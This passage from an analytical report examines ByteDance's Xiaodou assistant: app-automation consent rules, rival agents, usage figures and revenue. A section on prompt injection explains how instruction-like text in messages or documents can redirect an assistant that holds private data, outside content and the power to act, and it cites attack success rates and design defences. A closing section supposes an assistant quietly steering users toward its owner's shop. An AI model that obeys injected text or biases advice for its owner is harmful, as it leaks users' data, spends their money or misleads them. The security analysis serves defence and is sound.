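ByteDance replied in several statements, which DoNews summarises. On 3 December it said that the assistant needed the user's authorisation for high-risk permissions and didn't store screen content. Two days later, it restricted the assistant's use in finance apps and some games, and for earning scores or rewards automatically. Some media reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives, but an unnamed source denied this in TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025).

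### The protocol and its 30 days

The consumer version came out on 14 September 2026 with phone control as a beta feature, according to *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026). Alongside it, ByteDance published the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), a set of rules under which app makers can allow or refuse automation.

The best account of the details is by Zhang Ying (张颖, 2026), in *阿宝、小微和豆包*, a legal comparison of three Chinese agents. An app maker can set limits for a whole app, for particular pages or for particular purposes. It has seven options:

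- refuse all automation
- refuse it on certain pages
- forbid screenshots and simulated input
- forbid changes to content
- restrict publishing
- restrict deletion
- restrict the claiming of vouchers and other benefits

For the first 30 days, which ended on 14 October, the assistant could carry out whole tasks only in the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and apps whose makers had expressly agreed, such as the ride-hailing service Caocao. ByteDance would then gradually extend this to apps whose makers hadn't replied, in order of risk. 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手屏幕自动化协议公示期满，放开权限，阿里腾讯系App拒绝* (2026) reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused access to their apps, and that other companies could still refuse at any time.

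Fan Jialai (范佳来, 2026) reported in *豆包手机助手消费者版本发布* that ByteDance says screen-operating agents are developing quickly and need open, orderly rules, and that its assistant will respect every explicit refusal. The company also says that it collects only what is reasonable and necessary, leaves control with the user and limits the assistant's actions by level of risk. It has published a privacy white paper for the phone assistant.

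There is also a practical argument for this approach. Suppose a phone's owner could use 1,000 apps, each from a different maker, and that 50 makers agree, 50 refuse and 900 never answer. The assistant could operate only 50 apps if it needed the makers' agreement, but 950 if it only had to avoid apps whose makers had refused. Many of the 900 makers who never answer probably have no objection and just haven't read the protocol, and the phone's owner has asked for the help.

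But the objection also rests on these numbers, because ByteDance gets nearly all its access from companies that never agreed to anything. Zhang points to Article 140 of China's Civil Code, under which silence counts as an expression of intent only if the law provides for it, the parties have agreed on it or it fits their past dealings. It isn't obvious that any of these conditions holds for a small developer with no relationship with ByteDance. In Zhang's view, much depends on how well ByteDance publicised the protocol, whether refusing carries any burden, and whether automation helps or harms the app.

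The Huxiu column objects that ByteDance first obtains access to every app and only then promises not to use it where someone has refused. Other phone makers, such as Huawei, Honor and Xiaomi, use interfaces that the app maker provides, so they cannot access an app that offers none. The column acknowledges that the protocol is a real improvement, since it logs the assistant's actions and makes refusals take effect immediately.

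I find the objection convincing for payments, health and private messages, where one mistake can do lasting harm. It is weaker for checking a bus timetable. ByteDance partly reflects this difference by opening access to apps gradually according to risk, but the company decides which apps are risky.

### A voluntary standard for finance

The finance industry has gone further than the protocol. The Huxiu column quotes a recent security standard that bars third-party agents on phones from using system permissions to read or operate a financial app's screens without the institution's authorisation, so access is refused by default. The drafters include Postal Savings Bank, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, UnionPay, Ant, Huawei, Tencent Cloud and ByteDance's own cloud business, Volcano Engine.

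It is a group standard, which in China means an industry association issues it and companies adopt it voluntarily. Breaking it isn't in itself an offence, but a court or regulator could use it as a guide to reasonable practice. SAEP has even less formal weight because it is one company's own rules.

### How Alipay and WeChat ask for consent

Alipay and WeChat both introduced agents in June 2026. They mostly work with mini-programs, small apps from other businesses that run inside the main one. Zhang's comparison shows how differently the three companies treat someone who does nothing:

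| | Alipay's Abao (阿宝) | WeChat's Xiaowei (小微) | Doubao phone assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business that never responds | Included | Left out | Left out for 30 days, then gradually included |
| User's consent | One switch to the AI version opens all services | User has to authorise the use of mini-programs | User turns on phone control |
| Stronger protection | Separate confirmation for payments, funds and medical insurance | User makes payments in person; the agent won't post or send mass messages | App makers can restrict particular actions |

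Alipay's approach is the most convenient. Someone who switches to the AI version can ask for help with a bill straight away, but they have also given the agent access to their bills, orders and utility payments. To limit this, they have to turn off permissions one by one in the settings, which most people will never do, as Zhang points out.

WeChat asks the business first and then the user. It also provides an "AI card", a separate small wallet with limits the user sets. This is the safest design of the three for someone who doesn't read settings, though the agent can do less until businesses join.

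Alipay's agent also reads screens and simulates taps in mini-programs that have no suitable interface. Alipay belongs to Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, whose apps did not let ByteDance do the same. The dispute is about both safety and who controls users' access to services.

### No sign of screen control in Xiaodou

There is no public evidence that Xiaodou operates other apps through their screens, and what reviewers saw suggests that it uses software interfaces. Xiaodou said that it used commands for its Feishu reminder and that view counts were missing because of Douyin's software interface. Douyin normally shows creators the view counts of their own videos, so software that read the reviewer's screen could probably have found them.

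Apple doesn't let ordinary apps tap buttons in other apps, so Xiaodou's iPhone version almost certainly can't. An Android app could in principle, with the user's permission, and ByteDance hasn't ruled it out. For now, the arguments over SAEP apply to the phone assistant, while Xiaodou's risks come mainly from the data users connect to it.

### Prompt injection

One of those risks is an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the material to work on as one stretch of text, with no firm boundary between them. If a document contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, which gives whoever wrote the document some control over someone else's assistant.

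The damage this can do depends on what else the assistant can access. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned against combining private data, content from outsiders and a way to send information out. The table below replaces the third item with a broader one, the power to act, which also includes spending money.

| What the assistant has | What an attacker could achieve |
| --- | --- |
| Private data and outside content | A misleading answer to the user |
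| Outside content and the power to act | An unwanted message or order, with nothing private in it |
| Private data and the power to act | Very little, because the attacker's text never reaches the model |
| All three | Sending private data to a stranger, or spending the user's money |

Xiaodou can have all three. Anyone who knows a user's number can send a text message, and colleagues or clients can share Feishu documents. Phone calls also bring in outside content, since the model has to respond to what the other person says. According to ifanr's review, Xiaodou can also send messages when Feishu is connected. ByteDance limits whom Xiaodou may call, which makes it harder for an attacker to have information sent to a number of their choice.

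No one has published a security test of Xiaodou. The closest episode involved ByteDance's phone assistant. According to DoNews, in February 2026 the company dismissed claims of a vulnerability in that product as malicious exaggeration, and said it had received no proper report and had strengthened the product's protection. Without an independent test, readers can learn little from that exchange about the security of either product.

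Tests of other agents show that defences make attacks less likely to succeed but don't stop them all. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, ran 123 test cases on its browser agent and published the results in August 2025. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safety measures and 11.2% with them. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, which it still called a meaningful risk. Anthropic was testing its own product, but had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

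An attacker can send the same text to many people at almost no cost, so even a 1% success rate, which can sound negligible to a single user, can affect many people. If the text reaches 100,000 users and works on 1% of them, it succeeds 1,000 times.

Published rates can also be too optimistic, because real attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

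A stronger approach is to limit what a deceived model can do. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while another read outside content but couldn't use tools. Ordinary software tracked where each piece of data came from and blocked forbidden uses, such as sending a private file to an address that appeared in a stranger's email. The system completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing protection against the attacks it covers, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

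The seven-point loss is modest, but this design suits requests better than proactive service. When Xiaodou reads a text about a parcel and decides to send a reminder, it has no user request to plan from, because the outside message started the work. A sensible compromise would let such messages trigger only a notification to the user, and require a new instruction before Xiaodou sends, buys or shares anything.

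If a manipulated model writes the text on the confirmation screen, it can leave out the detail that would have alarmed the user. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should therefore show the exact recipient, file or amount. Even then, someone who approves 20 harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them.

### Trading data for service

Tech Fox's reviewer reasonably argues that giving up some personal data can be a fair exchange if people understand what they are giving, stay in control and get a more useful assistant in return. The parcel reminder, for example, needed access to text messages. Many people would gladly agree to that, and it would be patronising to forbid it because others wouldn't.

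Users can list the data they hand over, but it is much harder to predict what a model will infer from several sources together. The same reviewer, who writes about technology for a living, had only logged in and granted access, and the truck-game recommendations came as a shock. Most users will be less able to foresee what the app will infer.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A user who accepts a loss of privacy in exchange for parcel reminders can't accept it on behalf of an employer or a friend whose messages are in the same inbox.

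The balance of benefit and risk varies by connector. Connecting a calendar with few private entries is a low-risk way to find out whether Xiaodou is useful. Text messages and a work account expose other people and give attackers a way in, so the case for connecting them is weak until ByteDance explains clearly what it keeps and who else can use it.

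## Why ByteDance built a separate assistant, and how rivals differ

Xiaodou came out 77 days after Meta's Muse, and Phoenix Tech's reviewer found the two designs very similar. Press reports date the project to April 2026, five months before Muse, which suggests that ByteDance didn't start it as a copy. Much of this history comes from unnamed sources.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
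| 1 December 2025 | ByteDance previews the Doubao phone assistant | Company release |
| April 2026 | Internal tests of an assistant code-named Spell | Unnamed sources |
| Summer 2026 | ByteDance settles on the name Xiaodou | Unnamed source |
| 30 July | ByteDance starts merging the Feishu and Doubao product teams | Press report on a reorganisation |
| 25 August | ByteDance launches Doubao Work, an agent for office work | Company release |
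| 8 September | Meta launches Muse | Company release |
| 14 September | ByteDance launches the consumer phone assistant | Company release |
| Late September | Doubao staff work over a holiday on a rival to Muse | Gossip column, partly supported by Caixin's sources |
| By 11 November | Bloomberg reports plans for an assistant like Muse | Unnamed sources |
| 24 November | ByteDance opens Xiaodou to invited users | Company release |

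### From the phone assistant to Spell

The fullest account, Bu Shuqing's (卜淑情) *加入个人AI Agent大战！豆包被曝将推个人助理产品“Spell”，4月已内测*, relies on a Sina Tech report that cites one unnamed insider. According to the insider, the phone assistant's team led Spell, and ByteDance kept it quiet partly because of the coming phone launch. After Muse and another personal agent, Instinct, attracted attention abroad, ByteDance sped up the work and made Doubao's chat team jointly responsible.

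STAR Market Daily (科创板日报) printed nearly the same account on the same day, 29 September. The wording is so close that both outlets probably had one source, and someone inside ByteDance has a reason to stress that the company started before Meta. Caixin provided better support in October, when its own ByteDance insiders also gave April as the start, according to 凤凰网's *消息称字节、腾讯加速个人AI智能体研发，追赶Meta Muse* (2026). The accounts differ on whether the project or only its testing began in April, but both put the start well before Muse.

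The name also seems to be older than Muse. IT Home (IT之家), in *消息称豆包AI个人助手产品叫作“小豆”，计划推出独立App* (2026), relayed a report that ByteDance had chosen the name during the summer and planned a separate app. Eight weeks later, the report proved right about the name and the separate app, so its source evidently knew the product, which makes the summer date more credible. The report doesn't establish when ByteDance decided on a separate app.

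Meanwhile, ByteDance was reorganising around Doubao. IT Home's *消息称字节豆包最快下周发布对标腾讯WorkBuddy产品* (2026) describes the merger of the Feishu and Doubao product teams and a staff meeting on 6 August, where chief executive Liang Rubo said he planned to make Doubao a new core business, a status Douyin already had. Later that month, ByteDance said Doubao Work was a way to coordinate its products and technical resources better, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Neither report mentions Xiaodou, but a joint product team presumably made it easier to connect the assistant to Feishu.

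### Did Muse prompt Xiaodou?

If the April date is right, ByteDance can't have started Spell in response to Muse's release, but it could have known that competitors were working on personal agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes Muse as long in development.

Xiaodou's April start, under the same team that led the phone assistant, supports the idea that it continues that work. But the two products reach other apps in different ways, so ByteDance more likely carried over the handling of memory and long tasks. Ma reports that ByteDance also upgraded memory and personal context in the consumer phone assistant.

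The September reports support a different conclusion, that Muse changed the schedule. Phoenix Tech cited a gossip column, 大厂日爆, which claimed that Doubao's teams had spent the Mid-Autumn Festival rushing to rebuild a product to match Muse, and that a trial version was due by 30 September. I give the column little weight on its own, but Caixin's insider sources also described a push before the National Day holiday, which starts on 1 October.

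ByteDance launched its consumer phone assistant in September, six days after Meta released Muse. The launch removed one of the reported reasons for keeping Spell quiet, and the team would probably have had more time for Spell from then on even without Muse. But if the column is right about a deadline of a few days over a public holiday, that deadline is much easier to explain as a reaction to Muse.

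Xiaodou's four-page layout resembles Muse's, but this is weaker evidence because separate pages for chat and tasks are fairly obvious choices for this kind of app. Screenshots of Spell from before September would help settle the matter, but none are public.

TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans AI assistant similar to Meta’s Muse* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report via IT Home. According to Bloomberg, ByteDance co-founder Zhang Yiming outlined plans for the assistant to the AI team at an internal meeting. ByteDance released Xiaodou within two weeks, so Bloomberg's sources were right about the timing. It is unclear whether Zhang or the journalists compared the assistant to Muse.

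ByteDance would probably have released a personal agent even without Muse, but Muse probably made it do so sooner. It is harder to tell how much Muse changed the product.

字母榜's *“豆包宇宙”大爆发，chat还是焦点吗？* (2026), written two months before Xiaodou's release, argues that chatbots have become hard to tell apart and expensive to run, and that ByteDance is expanding into new uses partly to collect training data. Zhang mentioned a gap in ByteDance's pretraining data at the meeting Bloomberg reported, but there is no public evidence that ByteDance built Xiaodou to fill that gap or trains models on what users connect to Xiaodou.

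### What a separate app gains and gives up

ByteDance hasn't explained why Xiaodou has its own app. Companies can test a feature on a few users of an existing app, as Tencent is doing with Xiaowei, its assistant inside WeChat, so keeping the test small can't be the whole reason.

A separate app gives the designers more freedom. Doubao's users mostly expect to ask a question and get an answer. Xiaodou also needs room for standing tasks, connected data and unprompted suggestions, and ByteDance can rearrange these every week without disturbing people who only want to chat. The company can also charge for Xiaodou without appearing to charge for Doubao.

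Cost is another likely reason. 字母榜 reports that Doubao has over 200 million daily users and computing costs of tens of millions of yuan a day. It doesn't name its sources, so these figures are rough at best. An assistant that checks messages and documents in the background could cost much more per person than a chatbot. If it cost 1 yuan per user per day, serving all of Doubao's daily users would cost over 200 million yuan a day, while a beta with 10,000 users would cost 10,000 yuan a day.

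ByteDance could also limit these costs inside Doubao, with quotas or a waiting list. But people are less likely to feel the company has withheld something from them if the assistant is a separate app that requires an invitation code.

By making Xiaodou a separate app, ByteDance gives up easy access to Doubao's audience. People have to hear about Xiaodou, install it, find an invitation code and then connect their data, and some will drop out at each step. ByteDance keeps the data from Doubao, because people can log in with their existing account and bring their chat history.

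By August, ByteDance was already turning Doubao Work, essentially a mode inside the Doubao app, into a separate app, according to IT Home. It seems to have found an audience. According to a headline listed beside Caixin's *字节跳动推出个人AI智能体“小豆”* (2026), Doubao's office product had more than 8 million daily users in November, compared with more than 10 million for Tencent's WorkBuddy. But an office agent has an obvious use at work, and people may need more persuasion to install a second assistant for private errands.

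### How Xiaodou compares with its rivals

The main rivals differ most in where they run and what data their owners already have about people. The table gives the latest status reported by companies or established news outlets.

| Assistant | Where it runs | Personal data its owner holds | What it can do | Who can use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaodou (ByteDance) | Separate phone app | Doubao chats, Douyin viewing and purchases, Feishu documents | Send reminders, follow up tasks, use connected apps, phone businesses | People with an invitation code |
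| Muse (Meta) | Phone app, website and WhatsApp, with a computer in Meta's cloud | Facebook and Instagram activity | Use websites, send email, shop, phone businesses on paid plans | Released in the United States; free, with paid plans |
| Xiaowei (Tencent) | Inside WeChat | WeChat contacts, payments and use of mini-programs | Change settings, send messages, start calls, use authorised mini-programs | A small test group, as of August |
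| LightVela (Tencent) | In the cloud, reached through WeChat | Same owner as Xiaowei | Handle everyday requests around the clock | Developers in a trial, as of October |
| Qianwen Go (Alibaba) | Unclear | Shopping, maps and deliveries | Phone businesses; other abilities unclear | Unclear |
| Lingguang 2.0 (Ant) | Unclear | Alipay payments and bills | Unclear | Unclear |

The table has little on Qianwen Go and Lingguang because Phoenix Tech's review names both as rivals without describing them. Li Yutong's test shows only that Qianwen Go can make calls. Ant launched the original Lingguang in November 2025 as an AI app that could build small programs from a sentence, but that doesn't reveal much about version 2.0, which is a personal agent.

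**Muse** has the most fully documented design. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), each user's agent works on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that has a browser. The agent can therefore fill in forms on websites that offer no connector and keep working after the user closes the app. Xiaodou also works in the background, but none of its reviewers describes a browser it can operate.

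A second agent, called the Sentinel, runs on the same machine and has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse asks the user before it sends an email or buys something, and it keeps a full record of its actions. Users can let it read their email without letting it send any. Reviews of Xiaodou don't mention separate permissions of this kind. These descriptions of Muse come from Meta and don't show how well the protection works.

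**Xiaowei** is less ambitious so far. In June, Tencent's customer service told Beijing News (新京报) that Xiaowei could operate WeChat's own functions by text or voice and used several AI models. In August, Tencent disclosed that the test ran on WeLM, a customised model it had designed for privacy, efficiency and use in WeChat, according to 观点网's *腾讯启动微信AI智能体小微灰度测试 由定制模型WeLM驱动* (2026). A July review on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) called Xiaowei's connection to WeChat a "shallow bridge" (浅层桥接) and said deep integration would take time.

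**LightVela** is Tencent's other assistant. 凤凰网 reported that Tencent put it online at the end of September and calls it a "cloud personal assistant". Users reach it through WeChat, but it works in the cloud, which makes it closer to Muse than Xiaowei is.

The data each owner holds affects how well its assistant can help with a task such as organising a birthday dinner. Tencent is best placed to know whom the user would invite, since most people in China use WeChat to keep in touch with friends. ByteDance may know which restaurants the user has watched videos about. Alibaba has map and delivery data, and Ant knows what the user usually pays. No company has all of this data, and each would prefer the user to organise the dinner through its own assistant.

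An assistant also can't always use the data its company owns. Xiaodou, for example, had no connector for several of ByteDance's own apps. The table shows the data each company holds, not the data its assistant reads.

### What the user figures measure

The research firm QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users of Doubao in September 2026, 158 million of Alibaba's Qianwen and 123 million of DeepSeek, another Chinese chatbot, according to Phoenix Tech's review. Doubao's total is about 2.7 times Qianwen's, so ByteDance has many people to whom it can offer Xiaodou. But someone who asks Doubao one question in a month normally counts as a monthly user, and that person may not want to connect their text messages.

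The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans downloaded Meta's Muse 10.2 million times within 40 days, a pace that only 11 other apps had matched, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Revell (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* that Muse had also reached the top of Apple's free app chart, ahead of ChatGPT.

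Some of this reflects advertising. Sensor Tower estimated that Meta devoted 23% of its advertising spending to Muse in September and 39% in the first part of October. It also estimated that 30% of US users were still using the app after seven days. If that rate held for everyone who downloaded the app, about 3 million people would still have been using it after a week, which is good for a new app but far below the headline figure.

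Caixin reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced on 21 October that Muse had more than 10 million users. Caixin doesn't specify whether this counts everyone who had ever tried Muse or only regular users.

Neither kind of figure can be compared with the size of Xiaodou's beta, which ByteDance hasn't published. They also don't predict how many people will use an assistant for real errands. Suppose ByteDance offered Xiaodou to all of Doubao's monthly users, with these invented rates:

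| Stage | Share of the previous group | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use Doubao in a month | | 419 million |
| Try the assistant | 5% | 21 million |
| Connect at least one source of data | 40% | 8.4 million |
| Still have a standing task after a month | 30% | 2.5 million |

The final group would still be large, but it is less than 1% of the first.

Counting how often people open the app can also mislead. The parcel reminder helped Tech Fox's reviewer without being requested, while Phoenix Tech's reviewer spent extra time scrolling through Xiaodou to find finished files. The second reviewer looks more engaged by the usual measures. Better measures would be the share of suggestions people accept, the share of tasks that need no correction, and the number of standing tasks people keep after a month. ByteDance has published none of these for Xiaodou.

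### How an assistant could earn money

Subscriptions are the only source of income ByteDance has disclosed for Xiaodou, and they start at 68 yuan a month. Meta sells Muse plans for $20 and $100 but expects most people to stay on the free version, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

Doubao could cover its computing costs if about 13 million people, or 3% of its monthly users, paid 68 yuan a month. This assumes that computing costs 30 million yuan a day, which fits 字母榜's "tens of millions", or 900 million yuan a month. It ignores app-store fees and the extra cost of serving subscribers, who would probably be the heaviest users.

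Commissions are the alternative ByteDance knows best. 字母榜 repeats an earlier report that Doubao earned less than 1 million yuan a day, almost all of it from shopping commissions. That is small compared with the reported costs, but an assistant that notices when the cat food is running out could sell much more than a chatbot. At a 5% commission, a user would have to buy 1,360 yuan of goods a month through the assistant to bring in as much as the 68-yuan subscription.

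A company could sell sponsored suggestions in its assistant, or use the assistant's data to choose advertisements elsewhere. Meta promises not to share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. This covers the second use but wouldn't by itself prevent sponsored suggestions inside Muse. It is unknown whether ByteDance makes a similar promise for Xiaodou, or whether it plans to earn commissions or sell advertising there.

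### When the assistant's owner also sells the goods

ByteDance already sells through Doubao. According to 字母榜, the chatbot first linked to Douyin's shop in its answers, then added ordering and payment, and in April gained a shopping entry in its navigation bar. By then, an inattentive user could easily overlook the connection to Douyin. Doubao also moved into group-buying vouchers and began testing ride-hailing in Beijing and Hangzhou, as TechNode (2026) reported in June.

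Xiaodou's alerts about price drops and expiring vouchers often help both users and ByteDance. Users don't waste vouchers, and the company keeps sales that might otherwise have ended in refunds.

ByteDance's interests conflict with the user's when another shop has a better offer. Suppose a mouse costs 199 yuan on Douyin and 179 yuan elsewhere. If ByteDance earns 5% of the sale, it makes about 10 yuan by recommending its own shop, while the user pays 20 yuan more. Because Xiaodou tracks prices only in Douyin's shop, it would miss the cheaper mouse even if nobody at ByteDance intended to steer the user.

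Commissions could also affect how often the assistant interrupts. Under the earlier rule, with *b* for the benefit of a useful reminder and *c* for the cost of a useless one, the threshold for sending one is *c* / (*b* + *c*). If the company also counts its own gain, *g*, from each useful reminder that leads to a purchase, the threshold falls to

*c* / (*b* + *g* + *c*).

With *b* at 3 and *c* at 6, the user's threshold is still 67%, but if *g* is 3, the company's is 50%. Each extra message could look like a reasonable attempt to help, so a single user would find this bias very hard to spot.

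No one has shown that Xiaodou acts on this possible incentive. None of the three reviewers reports that it recommended a worse product because ByteDance would profit. A simple test would be to ask Xiaodou for a few hundred products that are cheaper outside Douyin and record whether it mentions the other shops each time.

ByteDance's rivals have similar conflicts of interest. Alibaba runs China's best-known shopping sites, and Tencent earns fees when people pay through WeChat. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it has an incentive to favour advertisers rather than its own shop. Charging for subscriptions reduces these incentives, but a company can still earn commissions on what subscribers buy. It would help more if the assistant showed when its owner earns money from a suggestion, and let users turn off shopping suggestions without losing their other reminders.
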